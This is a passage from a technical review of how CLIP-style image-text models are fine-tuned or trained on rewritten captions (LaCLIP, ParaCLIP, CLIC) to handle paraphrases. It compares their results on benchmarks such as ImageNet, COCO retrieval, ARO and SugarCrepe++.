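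Fine-tuning also lowered ImageNet accuracy from 63.3 to 49.9 percent. Fine-tuning on ordinary COCO captions alone lowered it to 53.2 percent, so the narrow data caused about three quarters of the loss. The success rate for finding COCO images rose from 30.5 to 49.7 percent, but ordinary fine-tuning achieved that as well.

### Rewriting the captions before training

Paraphrases can also be used in training without any hard negatives. Fan, Krishnan and colleagues (2023) did this with LaCLIP, described in *Improving CLIP Training with Language Rewrites*. They used the language model LLaMA to write four new versions of each web caption, guided by example pairs from chatbots, human writers and COCO. Each time an image came up in training, the program chose at random from the original caption and its four rewrites. The loss stayed the same, and training took no extra computation once the rewrites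 existed.

LaCLIP, which trains on rewritten captions, raised ImageNet accuracy from 62.0 to 64.4 percent with 400 million LAION pairs, and from 40.2 to 48.4 percent with the much smaller CC12M. The rewrites vary more than strict paraphrases would. One changes "man driving a car through the mountains" to a man "confidently navigating a winding mountain road with breathtaking views", which adds details the photograph may not show and omits the car.

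Kim and colleagues stayed closer to the original meaning and fine-tuned existing models instead of training from scratch. For each of five million LAION captions, a language model first wrote a plain version without product codes and similar clutter. It then paraphrased that version while avoiding its words, so "reversible" might become "can be flipped over". Their method, ParaCLIP, keeps the image encoder frozen and trains the text encoder with three contrastive losses:

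$$L_{\text{total}}=L(\text{image},c'')+L(c,c')+L(c',c'')$$

Here $c$ is the web caption, $c'$ the plain version and $c''$ its paraphrase. The last two terms compare texts with each other.

Kim and colleagues searched COCO with 4,155 queries and human-checked paraphrases of them, then compared the top ten images for each query with those for its paraphrase. Average overlap, the first measure in the table, is high when the two lists share images near the top. Text similarity is the correlation between the model's similarity scores and human ratings of sentence pairs, times 100. The retrieval columns show how often the right result is in the top five.

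| Starting model, before → after ParaCLIP | Average overlap | Text similarity | ImageNet | Finding captions | Finding images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 67.2 → 72.2 | 65.1 → 72.2 | 63.4 → 63.5 | 75.0 → 77.0 | 54.8 → 58.8 |
| OpenCLIP (LAION-400M) | 67.6 → 71.3 | 67.2 → 70.1 | 60.2 → 60.8 | 76.5 → 76.1 | 59.4 → 59.4 |
| OpenCLIP (LAION-2B) | 70.6 → 73.2 | 69.6 → 71.6 | 66.5 → 65.5 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 64.8 → 63.3 |
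| LaCLIP | 69.9 → 73.5 | 58.8 → 71.4 | 64.5 → 64.5 | 68.1 → 73.6 | 55.5 → 58.0 |

Before fine-tuning, LaCLIP has 2.3 points more overlap than the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M, but it is 8.4 points worse at finding captions and has a much lower text similarity. Loose rewrites could plausibly have this effect because they teach the text encoder to group captions that don't quite mean the same thing, though other differences in training may also contribute.

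ParaCLIP improves the overlap for every model with little loss on other tasks, although the LAION-2B model loses a point on ImageNet and 1.5 points on image retrieval. For OpenAI's model, a second measure, the number of shared images divided by the number of distinct images across the two lists, rises from 57.7 to 63.3 percent. In practice, this is an increase of only about half an image, from roughly 7.3 to 7.8 shared images out of ten.

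Some of that gain comes from the additional training. Fine-tuning on the original web captions alone raises the overlap from 67.2 to 68.9. Matching images to the captions and both kinds of paraphrase raises it to 71.3, and ParaCLIP's combination of losses, which includes comparisons between texts, raises it to 72.2. Those comparisons mainly help with text similarity. Training with only those comparisons lowers ImageNet accuracy to 56.7 percent, so the text encoder needs the image loss to stay aligned with the frozen image encoder.

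ParaCLIP also makes models better at rejecting ARO's wrong captions. On the relation task, OpenAI's model gains only one point, while the other four models Kim and colleagues tested gain 8 to 14. But those four started at about chance or below, and no model ends above 61 percent. On the attribute task, the gains are 1 to 4 points and the best result is 66.5 percent. Learning to accept more paraphrases didn't make the models worse at these tasks, but they still often fail to connect attributes to the right objects.

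### Training on pairs of pictures

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) combines correct and incorrect caption variations in one method, CLIC. The method joins two unrelated photographs into one image and builds five captions from their detailed descriptions. For example, it might join a photograph of a dog on a sofa with one of a red bicycle by a wall.

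- The first right caption joins the opening sentences: "A dog lies on a sofa. A red bicycle leans on a wall."
- The second has the same sentences in reverse order.
- The third and fourth each join one later sentence from each description, in random order.
- The wrong caption exchanges a word of the same type between the opening sentences: "A bicycle lies on a sofa. A red dog leans on a wall."

All four correct captions have to match the image and score higher than the wrong one. Another term in the loss reduces the distance between the embeddings of the first two captions, which differ only in order. Every other training step uses ordinary single photographs so that the model doesn't overfit to joined ones. Training changes only the text encoder, as in ParaCLIP.

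The correct captions therefore vary in sentence order and content, much as in DeBias-CLIP's sentence sampling, but CLIC doesn't paraphrase individual sentences. The next table shows whether this variation helps with real rewordings. All models derive from OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The first two result columns give image-to-text and text-only accuracy on SugarCrepe++, averaged over the replacement and swap groups. Retrieval again uses COCO and counts a query as correct if the right result is in the top five.

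| Model | Replacements | Swaps | ImageNet | Finding captions | Finding images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 69.5 / 60.5 | 45.7 / 25.9 | 63.3 | 74.1 | 54.6 |
| NegCLIP (trained on COCO) | 70.5 / 74.1 | 56.4 / 44.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 72.2 |
| DAC-LLM | 53.7 / 59.6 | 32.2 / 18.1 | 51.1 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| CLIC (trained on COCO) | 73.5 / 79.4 | 52.9 / 47.2 | 62.7 | 82.9 | 68.2 |
| CLIC (trained on LAION) | 75.6 / 60.1 | 61.1 / 27.9 | 61.7 | 75.9 | 60.0 |
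| CLIC (trained on RedCaps) | 76.0 / 57.6 | 61.5 / 23.1 | 62.3 | 76.0 | 59.5 |

DAC-LLM scores far below CLIP on this test, although it beats CLIP on replacements in the old two-caption test, with 89.4 percent to CLIP's 80.0. This confirms Kamath and colleagues' finding on a different set of captions, with more natural rewordings than "ingesting woman".

CLIC trained on LAION or RedCaps improves image-to-text accuracy by about 6 points on replacements and 15 on swaps, and loses 1 to 2 points on ImageNet. Its advantage over NegCLIP depends on the training data. When both train on COCO, CLIC is better on replacements and NegCLIP is better on swaps. SugarCrepe++ also uses COCO photographs, so training on COCO may give both models some advantage.

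Peleg and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. Training with joined pictures, one right caption and the hard negative improved accuracy on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. Adding the other right captions and the loss on reordered sentences then raised SugarCrepe++ accuracy significantly and lowered SugarCrepe accuracy slightly. This is the same trade-off as with hard positives, but with a smaller drop in accuracy.

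Training only the text encoder produced a large gain, and in Peleg and colleagues' tests it worked better than training the whole model. But the RedCaps version's text-only scores fell while its image-to-text scores rose. The same happened with CLIPA, a larger CLIP-style model. After training on RedCaps, its image-to-text accuracy on swaps rose from 45.8 to 61.2 percent, while its text-only accuracy fell from 30.8 to 22.8 percent. So the text encoder can limit matching, but the distance between two captions is a poor measure of how much.

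CLIC's best result comes from fine-tuning CLIPS, a large model that already did well at retrieval. Fine-tuning on RedCaps raised CLIPS's image-to-text accuracy from 79.3 to 84.9 percent on replacements and from 60.6 to 75.1 percent on swaps, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.4 to 77.2 percent. The fine-tuned model still scores a wrong caption higher than at least one correct caption in a quarter of the swap cases, where people almost never make a mistake.
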